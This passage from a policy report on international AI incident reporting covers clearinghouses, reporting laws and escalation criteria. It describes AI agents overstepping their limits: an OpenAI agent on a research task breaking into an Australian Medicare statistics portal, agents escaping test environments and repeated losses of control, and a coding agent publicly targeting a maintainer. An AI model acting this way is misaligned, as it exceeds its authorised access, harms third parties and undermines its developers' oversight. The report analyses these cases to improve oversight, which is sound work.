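Governments could begin by recognising each other's test results only when they show a danger. If a competent laboratory gets a model to do something dangerous, the model can do it, whatever other laboratories found. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, since the testers may have used poor prompts or stopped too early. Under this rule, the British finding about GPT-6 Astra would be enough for other countries to require precautions, and Irregular's less alarming finding would not override it. A company would also gain nothing by taking its model to the most lenient laboratory. But a government might exaggerate a danger to keep a foreign competitor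 out of its market. The agreement could therefore require the testing country to let another member's institute repeat the test before the finding takes lasting effect, with temporary precautions in the meantime.

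## How would an information clearinghouse on AI risks work?

An information clearinghouse would get reports on AI risks to the people who can act on them. Parts of such a system already exist. Public databases record incidents reported in the news, some companies exchange warnings privately, and two expert bodies summarise the research. But nobody has the job of receiving confidential reports from developers around the world and alerting everyone else at risk. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the government first heard about it 83 days later, in an email to a public inbox.

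### What information would it handle?

A clearinghouse would need different rules for different kinds of information, because some of it is useful only if shared within hours and some does harm if it spreads too soon.

| Information | Who has it first? | Who needs it? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | The developer or the victim | The victim, other developers and governments | Hours for the victim, days for the others |
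| Near misses | Usually only the developer | Developers running similar tests or products | Days or weeks |
| Vulnerabilities in software or models | Whoever finds the flaw | People who can fix it, then everyone exposed to it | Hours if attackers are already using it, otherwise days |
| Evaluation results | Developers and AI safety institutes | Governments, customers and other testers | Before release and after major changes |
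| Scientific assessments | Researchers | Lawmakers and people who write standards | Months |

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what they shouldn't, and the program's maker can usually repair it. A model vulnerability might be a way of phrasing requests that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The same trick often works on models from several companies, so all of those companies need the warning, and they may need to retrain their models or add filters.

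One event can produce several of these kinds of information. If an AI agent gets into a hospital's network, the hospital has had an incident, the maker of its software has a flaw to repair, and evaluators have new evidence of what the model can do. Each needs different details about the event.

### From detection to published lessons

A report would go through seven steps.

1. *Detection.* Somebody has to notice the event. Developers have the most complete logs, but outsiders sometimes find traces too. In September 2026 the research laboratory Transluce found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website, according to Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.
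2. *Report.* The first message should be short. It needs to say what happened, when, who may be affected and whom to call. A full account can follow.
3. *Check.* Staff confirm that the event happened and find out whose system was involved, ideally by comparing the developer's logs with the victim's. Some of the activity that Transluce found was not clearly attributable to OpenAI.
4. *Classification.* Staff record the kind of event, the harm it did and the harm it could have done. They then apply escalation criteria, the rules that decide whether an incident must be reported or needs an international response.
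5. *Distribution.* The victim gets everything it needs for repairs. Other developers get the method of failure without the company's secrets, and governments get a summary, with sensitive details for their security agencies. The public gets a version that leaves out any flaw still open to attack.
6. *Response.* The developer stops the system and the victim closes the hole. Other developers search their own logs and report back, so that the clearinghouse can tell whether one company has a problem or all of them do.
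7. *Published lessons.* The clearinghouse explains what went wrong and what would have prevented it, and the authors of safety protocols revise them.

### The Medicare breach, step by step

The agent that broke into the Australian website had been given the routine task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

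| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |
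| 23 September | The prime minister tells the public | 96 |

Detection took the longest. OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of old training and evaluation runs, which it began after the Hugging Face incident. A clearinghouse can't warn people about an event nobody has noticed, but people can use a warning about one event to work out where to look for others. OpenAI had seen models leave a test environment in late May, about three weeks before the agent reached Medicare. If it had reported this at the time, a clearinghouse could have asked it to check its other runs. This might not have stopped the breach, but OpenAI would probably have found it sooner.

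OpenAI then waited about four weeks before telling Services Australia. According to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), from the blog Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has said that it meant to give agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short first report would have avoided most of this delay.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia went to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. It arrived at 2.42am, and staff found it almost 36 hours later in their daily check of the inbox, although the agency has a security centre that works around the clock. OpenAI described the problem as a "security vulnerability", and the agency treated it as one. Staff checked the flaw, began repairs, and confirmed it five days after the email arrived. That was reasonable for an ordinary vulnerability, but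 the email also described an AI model that had found and used the flaw, which should have interested officials far outside the agency's security team.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, came to a similar conclusion. It found that incident procedures worked for malicious hacking but were not designed to recognise a novel event of this kind. The review considered the immediate effects on security less important than what the breach revealed about the country's preparedness. A clearinghouse should therefore rate an event's novelty separately from its harm. With a single severity score, the Medicare breach could have looked minor because nobody found that patients' data had leaked.

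The response was slow even after Services Australia had confirmed the flaw. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email had offered a briefing. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. By then it had named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

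The government also published the lessons in stages. On 10 November it released the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government has since published the full review, which is mainly about how Australian agencies should prepare, so another developer would learn less from it about how to contain an agent.

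### The main design choices

Reporting to a clearinghouse could be voluntary or mandatory. Voluntary reporting is quick to start, and people may write more frankly when no regulator is assessing their reports. In September, OpenAI began publishing reports under its own disclosure framework, starting with six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). But voluntary reporting makes honest companies look worse than silent ones. Mandatory reporting reduces that problem, though companies may then disclose only the minimum.

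Australia's review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, but it created no duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The prime minister has promised compulsory reporting of AI security breaches and a new regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), and the government plans legislation for 2027.

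A duty to report incidents does not guarantee that anyone investigates them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, notes that several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements when this year's incidents happened. The public still learned of them only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. The European rules, under which OpenAI notified officials about Hugging Face, do not require an independent investigation. It would probably be best to require reports of serious incidents, have outsiders investigate the worst, and keep reports of near misses voluntary. Near misses are so numerous and hard to define that a legal duty to report them all would create a lot of paperwork and argument.

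The clearinghouse needs to know who sent a report so that it can ask questions, and the victim of a break-in by an AI agent needs to know whose agent it was. Other recipients usually need to know only how the agent got in. Confidential reporting, in which staff know the sender's name but remove it before passing the report on, meets most of these needs. However, there are so few frontier developers that a technical detail may identify the company, so removing the name protects them less than it would protect one hospital among thousands. Fully anonymous reports are harder to check, but employees who fear for their jobs may be unwilling to send any other kind.

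If every sentence in an incident report could become evidence, a company's lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible. Yet complete immunity would let a reckless company escape liability by confessing. Australia's review calls for prompt reports but also proposes options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. A law could bar investigators from using the report as evidence but still let them demand the original logs and question staff, so the company would remain liable for what it did. A company should lose this protection if it lies or reports late without a good reason.

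The clearinghouse could be one central database or a set of linked national ones. A central database would let analysts quickly spot patterns across countries, but it would also hold details of unrepaired flaws and dangerous techniques that any intelligence service would want to steal. Governments that distrust each other would leave out their most sensitive cases. Linked national databases avoid much of this problem because each country keeps its full reports and sends the others a summary in a common format. The summaries need shared incident numbers. Otherwise the Hugging Face breach could appear as three incidents, one from each company and one from a European regulator.

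A linked system looks more realistic for now, with a small international office to maintain the format and send urgent alerts. But a country without a national body has nobody to receive those alerts, so the office should also accept reports directly.

### What already exists

The OECD has produced two parts of a clearinghouse. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which opened in 2023, uses software to search the world's news for events in which AI caused harm or could plausibly have done so. The OECD calls the second kind "hazards", and they include many near misses. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework, which lists 29 pieces of information that a report might contain, from the type of harm to the kind of AI system. Only seven are compulsory, so that a small agency or a victim with few technical details can still submit a usable report. The framework could supply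 the common format for linked national databases, but countries do not have to use it or send anyone their reports.

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020. Anyone can submit an event, and editors decide whether it qualifies and group articles about the same event under one number. By 2025 it had recorded more than 1,000 incidents, including deepfake scams, wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars. The database is useful for finding examples and comparing kinds of harm, but most of its evidence comes from news reports, which seldom contain a model's logs or explain an incident's technical cause.

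Neither collection is close to complete, and nobody knows what share of incidents they contain. An event enters a news-based database only if somebody discovers it, a journalist reports it, and the software or an editor identifies it as an AI incident. Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen each year, and the press covers 10% of them in the first year and 20% in the next. The count doubles from 100 to 200 although the number of harmful events hasn't changed. Coverage may grow as AI becomes more newsworthy, and may shrink for familiar harms, such as voice-cloning fraud, once editors tire of them. It also differs between countries, since an event in California attracts more reporters than a similar one in rural Kenya.

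Stanford University's AI Index, using the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Harm may well have increased too, because many more people were using AI, but we can't tell by how much from the count alone.

OpenAI's disclosures show the same problem. By 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, adds that OpenAI rated two of the newest cases "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. A chart by publication date would put the peak in autumn instead of early summer, and even a chart by date of occurrence would partly measure how thoroughly OpenAI had searched its logs. A developer that had not searched would appear to have had no incidents.

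To measure harm better, a database would also need data on how much people use each system and how hard each developer looks for problems. Analysts could then compare incidents per million hours of agent activity among companies that look equally hard. News reports don't contain either figure, so developers would have to provide both.

Companies also share information privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and later joined by Amazon and Meta, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can't judge how well this works because the exchanges are confidential. In August 2026 another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, for sharing information about threats involving AI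 agents, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). These schemes can be faster than governments, but victims outside them, such as Services Australia, have no right to a warning.

### The proposal for an AI information-sharing centre

Several industries, including banking, energy and healthcare, have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), an organisation through which competitors exchange security warnings. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) suggest one for AI. They interviewed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, then held a workshop to rank possible improvements in AI security. Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

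They argue for a new centre because existing cybersecurity channels do not consistently collect AI-specific failures, remove the sensitive details and pass the rest to competing laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum does some of this, but they think its membership is too narrow and its exchanges include too little security detail and day-to-day coordination. Speed also matters more than in most industries, because a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant in a few months.

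The centre would handle incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities, threats and lessons about defence. Gekker and colleagues describe several conditions for making it work:

- *Access.* Members would see information according to tiers, under enforceable rules, and could use it only to reduce risks. Anonymisation and aggregation would protect company secrets.
- *Legal protection.* Companies that report in good faith might receive some protection from liability. The rules would also have to deal with antitrust law, since competitors would be meeting to exchange information.
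- *Speed.* Early warnings and practical advice would take priority over complete reports.
- *Money and participation.* Members could pay fees and might have to contribute reports in return for access, so that nobody only listens.
- *Government.* The centre would exchange warnings with public agencies in both directions without handing over the details of companies' models.

The clearinghouse is one option in a broad agenda, and Gekker and colleagues leave its membership, budget and exact rules for others to design. They also list smaller projects that could start without it, including a shared classification of incidents and a curated dataset for researchers. Several of these researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclose that some of the agenda's recommendations, such as more security testing and auditing, could increase demand for those services. This is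 a reason for some caution about the agenda's rankings, but the argument for sharing warnings doesn't depend on them.

An ISAC would probably be best at telling one developer what another has just learned. It would do less for the public, because its members would control what it disclosed. It would also need foreign partners. In the Medicare case, an American centre could have warned other laboratories to search their logs, but it would have needed a contact in Canberra to help the victim. The proposal is therefore more convincing as one part of a linked system than as the whole clearinghouse.

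### Who turns the evidence into a shared assessment?

Incident reports describe what has already happened. Governments also need someone to interpret these reports together with the research, and two international bodies do this.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It must produce an annual summary for governments, and it can write shorter papers on particular subjects. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel followed its preliminary report in July with the paper on agents that examined the Hugging Face breach.

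That paper also shows the panel's main limitation, which is that it has no power to demand logs or question a company's staff and so had to rely on other people's accounts. A clearinghouse could give the panel better evidence, including near-miss data with company names removed. The panel could then tell governments whether a type of failure was becoming more common, which one company's disclosures can't establish.

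Participants in the Bletchley summit asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with shorter updates between them. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The United States declined to back that edition. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations.

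Bengio's team describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act before the evidence is clear may choose useless measures, while those that wait may act too late. The report can help them see how strong the evidence is. But it comes out about once a year, and the second edition appeared months before the breaches of summer 2026. It also depends heavily on published research, so it can miss what companies know about their own unreleased models.

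The two bodies overlap, and Bengio is also a member of the UN panel. Some duplication is useful because a finding is stronger if both bodies reach it independently. The UN panel has the wider political mandate, while the safety report can examine technical questions in more depth. Neither is fast enough to issue a warning on the day of an incident, such as an AI agent escaping.

### The US–China channel

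The United States and China have agreed to build a channel for urgent warnings. On 20 September 2026, before President Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York an alert system for AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept the dispute over chip exports out of the discussion.

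After the visit, the two governments described the channel in nearly identical sentences. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". In November Bessent said the channel was meant to give rapid warning of serious incidents involving either country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The governments also planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models, but the channel was still under development, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on 12 November.

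Most of the details that would make the channel usable are not public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not explained what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. They had not published a response time either, though Bessent wanted warnings to be prompt. Public accounts of the Shenzhen summit two days later covered human control and guardrails but not these details. The governments may have settled some of them privately, and they have good reasons to keep a few secret, such as the contact numbers.

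The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory escapes a test and damages the computers of an American electricity company. American officials might see a state attack and prepare to retaliate. If Beijing quickly named the laboratory, admitted the accident and offered technical help, they would have another explanation. But they would have to decide whether to believe it, since a government planning a real attack could send the same message.

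That kind of trust is hard to build during an emergency. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the US and Chinese governments first need a habit of talking. They could practise with minor incidents and false alarms, each time checking whether the right person answered and whether the information proved true. They could also agree on a few facts that every first message should include, such as the time, the system involved, whether it is still running and how to reach the engineers trying to stop it.

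## Would the reporting rules catch the incidents that matter?

AI reporting laws would probably miss many of the incidents that matter. California's law, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, mostly require a report only after a model has killed or injured people or done enormous damage, so they may not cover an agent that breaks into a company's systems. The EU's rules for the most capable models cover hacking better, but a voluntary code sets the exact deadlines. None of these rules deals well with harm that builds up from thousands of small events. Broader rules would catch more incidents but could leave regulators with more reports than they can read.

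### What the laws require

The EU has two reporting duties that are easy to confuse. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 73* lists the deadlines, and its *Article 3* defines a serious incident. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats it as a separate duty. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for these reports for companies that sign it.

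Article 73 does not apply yet, because EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems this year. The reporting duty will now begin in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission's final guidance, due in August 2025, had not appeared by mid-2026.

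The definitions in California's SB 53 (California State Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) are nearly identical to those in New York's RAISE Act (New York State Legislature, *A. 9449*). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version replaced the earlier threshold of 100 casualties with California's figure of more than 50. *Section 1422* (New York State Legislature, 2026) contains New York's deadlines.

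| | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, most capable models (Article 55 and the Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's developer | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury after someone gains access to the weights; death or injury from loss of control; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | As in California |
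| Numerical threshold | None | None | For catastrophic risk, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | As in California |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
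| Recipient | Usually the market surveillance authority where the incident happened | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, as in California |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025, though the Code's deadlines are only for signatories | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

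New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't delay the deadline by leaving its investigation open. Both states require reports from every developer of a frontier model, but they fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The Hugging Face breach shows how narrow the American definitions are. Nobody died, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. Only the deception clause might have applied, and it excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law after the governor vetoed a broader bill, called the narrower version a mistake. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according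 to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

California therefore had to investigate to get the details. Its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, as Duball reported on 2 October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and sued the company on 16 November. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The two figures may be counts of different things, and no court has tested the allegation. But if the allegation is right, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of those 80-plus incidents.

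The Code's five-day limit would have worked better for the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, so a report would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. However, companies report to the EU's AI Office under the Code, and that office would still have had to tell the Australian government.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

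*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and applies them to ten documented incidents. This decision comes after the decision about whether a company must tell its own government. The researchers collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and rules in other fields, then reduced them to eight, which an assessor works through in order.

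1. *AI causation.* Did AI help cause the event, and how certain is that?
2. *Scope.* Do existing rules exclude this kind of event, as many do for military AI?
3. *Immediate escalation.* Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model? Any of these is enough, even without confirmed harm.
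4. *Pattern.* Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. *Harm.* What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. *Spread across borders.* Do countries need to work together to contain it?
7. *Irreversible harm across borders.* Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. *Near miss.* Did a narrowly avoided event reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

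There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, and it applies when an incident either meets the third criterion or causes harm of at least level 4 that also spreads across borders. "Alert" means governments should share information or offer help, for example after a near miss. "Discard" means no international response is necessary.

| Incident | Result |
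|---|---|
| A state-sponsored group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok mass-produced sexual images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| Large numbers of chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
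| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
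| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI to mass-produce fake news | Escalate |
| A network of Russian-linked websites planted disinformation in the data used to train chatbots | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role, such as the spying campaign, which met the third criterion immediately. They were less reliable when the harm was gradual or had not happened yet. The criteria excluded the school shooting because AI was a possible way of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. If the allegation against OpenAI is true, the company failed to report the danger, and the criteria would not have covered that failure.

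### The deepfakes and the exposed database

At the peak, Grok's users were producing about 6,700 sexual images an hour. An assessor would struggle to show that the harm from any single image required AI, but AI's role in producing images on this scale is clear. No exclusion applied. The third criterion did not apply either, because the case involved no weapon, stolen weights or loss of control.

One image might rate level 2 or 3 for harm, below the threshold. But the images all came from the same feature, so an assessor can judge them together under the fourth criterion. Gomez and colleagues rated the combined harm at level 4 or 5. That rating and the spread across borders led to escalation.

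That rating is open to challenge. Gomez and colleagues also report that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored only level 3, in several categories, because the scale measures distress and loss of dignity poorly, and the design has no rule for combining categories. An assessor who followed the written scale strictly might therefore have issued only an alert. The scale also makes no adjustment for vulnerable victims, although sexual images of children are more serious than the same images of adults.

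The EU has dealt with the deepfakes by other means. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, as AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

In the Moltbook case, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into a database containing about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, the codes that let software use an account. A strict assessor might have stopped at the first criterion, since exposed databases were common long before AI agents. Gomez and colleagues continued and rated the actual harm at level 2 or 3, which was too low to escalate. Criminals with the same access could have raised the harm to level 4 or 5, so the eighth criterion applied and the result was an alert.

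None of the duties in the first table clearly required anyone to report the Moltbook exposure. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that makes companies report near misses. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, signatories include near-miss data only when it is connected to a serious incident.

### Four ways to miss an incident

From these tests and the texts of the laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four design faults. One is a trigger that waits for confirmed harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may know within hours, but under California's reporting rule the theft counts only if it results in death or injury. That could happen months later in another country, where the developer would never hear of it. (The study quotes a slightly wider definition that includes property damage, but SB 53 uses that one to protect whistleblowers, not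 to decide what companies must report.)

The study's remedy is a short list of events that companies must always report, modelled on the World Health Organization's rules on diseases such as smallpox. It would cover events that leave little time to act, are likely to cause severe and permanent harm, and develop where no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. Gomez and colleagues consider California's clause on deception the only existing trigger of this kind, but the EU's Code also requires signatories to report a theft of weights within five days, even if nobody has used the stolen copy.

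Laws also miss incidents when they set thresholds for each incident separately. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident", so a thousand small harms with the same cause may not have to be reported. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has a better rule, which requires banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause. Suppose a faulty update locks 40,000 customers out of a bank's app on three occasions, with different customers each time. No single failure reaches DORA's threshold of 100,000 clients, but together they affect 120,000. The Code lets AI companies put similar incidents in one report, but this only reduces paperwork, because each incident must already be serious.

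Aggregation is harder when several companies are involved, because each sees only its own users. Pooling their data would not always be enough. Gomez and colleagues conclude that AI companies' combined records would not have revealed the links between the Russian campaigns, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered.

Thresholds can also be impossible to test. To apply the EU's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to identify every relevant law, decide what violates it and find signs of a violation in its own data. California's figures are precise, but so high that a breach causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. DORA again falls between the two, with several moderate thresholds: more than 10% of a firm's users or 100,000 clients affected, over 24 hours of disruption, at least two EU countries involved, or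 losses above €100,000. An AI law could count the outside accounts an agent entered, or the minutes it kept running after an order to stop. These numbers do not measure harm directly, but a developer can get them from its logs.

The fourth fault is applying rules for single events to continuous harm. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic's researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for "disempowerment", such as distorting a user's beliefs or decisions, in fewer than one in 1,000. That rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Such harm has no start date and affects many countries all the time. Counting it as an incident would therefore trigger the reporting rules permanently, but excluding it would leave a major risk unreported.

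Gomez and colleagues propose an alarm that responds to change. Banks handle fraud similarly. They expect some losses and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously instead of in occasional studies. Regulators could then set the alarm to go off at a sudden spike, a sustained increase or a fixed limit.

Suppose the normal rate is seven affected users in every 10,000, and companies must report when it reaches ten. If a new version of a chatbot raised the rate to 11, the company would have to report it. But if the rate stayed at seven while the service grew from 700 million to 900 million users, the number affected would rise from 490,000 to 630,000 without triggering a report. A rule based only on the rate would also leave today's level of harm unreported, however bad it is. The rule would need a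 limit on the total number affected as well, and an outside check that the company had not lowered the measured rate by changing how it detects distress.

### How good is the evidence?

Gomez and colleagues tested their own design on cases they chose themselves, so the results cannot show that the criteria work in general. Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the criteria would miss an incident that matters. Most of the ten had already attracted attention, and the sample included no large set of ordinary faults and complaints, so it can't show how many false alarms the criteria would raise. No independent panel decided beforehand what the right answers were.

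The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently, and the coding agent case is a good candidate for disagreement. They rated it only as an alert, although loss of developer control is a reason for immediate escalation. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so it is hard to say who lost control, or whether anyone did. A better test would give the same incidents, including some that turned out to be harmless, to several teams working independently.

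The four design faults have stronger evidence behind them than the ten results, because anyone can check the faults against the laws. The study covers regulation up to April 2026, and the breaches that followed in the summer support its main criticism. The Hugging Face attack would have met the third criterion as a loss of control, although it apparently did not qualify under SB 53.

### Could wider triggers produce too many reports?

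The same criterion might also have escalated all 80 or more losses of control that California says OpenAI admitted, though probably few of them needed a response from several governments. Companies may also report trivial events to avoid a fine, especially when the deadline is short and the definition is vague.

A wide reporting rule can lead officials to find fewer serious incidents than a narrow one. Suppose 100 serious incidents and 20,000 harmless anomalies happen in a year. A wide rule catches 95 of the serious incidents and 5% of the anomalies, which makes 1,095 reports. A narrow rule catches only 60 of the serious incidents and 0.2% of the anomalies, which makes 100 reports. If staff can investigate 300 reports and pick them at random, they will find about 26 serious incidents under the wide rule and all 60 under the narrow one. Real officials would not pick at random, so a wide rule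 could still be better if they can quickly tell which reports are urgent.

The rules would work better with a low threshold for telling a national authority and a much higher one for involving other countries. Gomez and colleagues designed their criteria for deciding when to involve other countries, so legislators should not simply copy them into a company's reporting duties. If an agent leaves its test environment but stays inside its developer's network, the developer could report it in a short entry on a monthly list. If the agent reaches someone else's computer, the developer should report it within days, and if the victim is abroad, the authority should warn that country. With a monthly list, a regulator would have learned of OpenAI's late-May escapes by the end of June, more than two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

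## What have shared safety systems in other fields achieved?

Aviation safety and the ozone treaty are great successes, while international warning systems have a mixed record. Governments usually report a danger within days of recognising it, but they often recognise it late and occasionally deny it. AI has some features that helped the successful systems, such as a small number of leading producers, but it lacks others, most importantly a reliable way for outsiders to detect what has gone wrong.

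### Disease outbreaks and the 24-hour rule

The International Health Regulations come closest to a worldwide duty to report danger. They bind almost every country, and governments rewrote them in 2005 after China had concealed the early spread of the lung disease SARS. According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, a government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious event and then, if it may be an international emergency, 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). The amended text of 2024, reproduced by the Council of the EU, keeps the 24-hour limit.

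To assess an event, officials ask whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. They must report it if at least two answers are yes. They must always report smallpox and a few other diseases.

WHO can ask a country about a possible health emergency before the government reports one. A worrying news story is enough to prompt a request, and the country must reply within 24 hours. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, reports that WHO sent 255 such requests in 2025 and received answers to 61% of them on time. WHO did not explain what happened to the other 100 or so requests. It substantiated most of the events it assessed that year (396 of 472).

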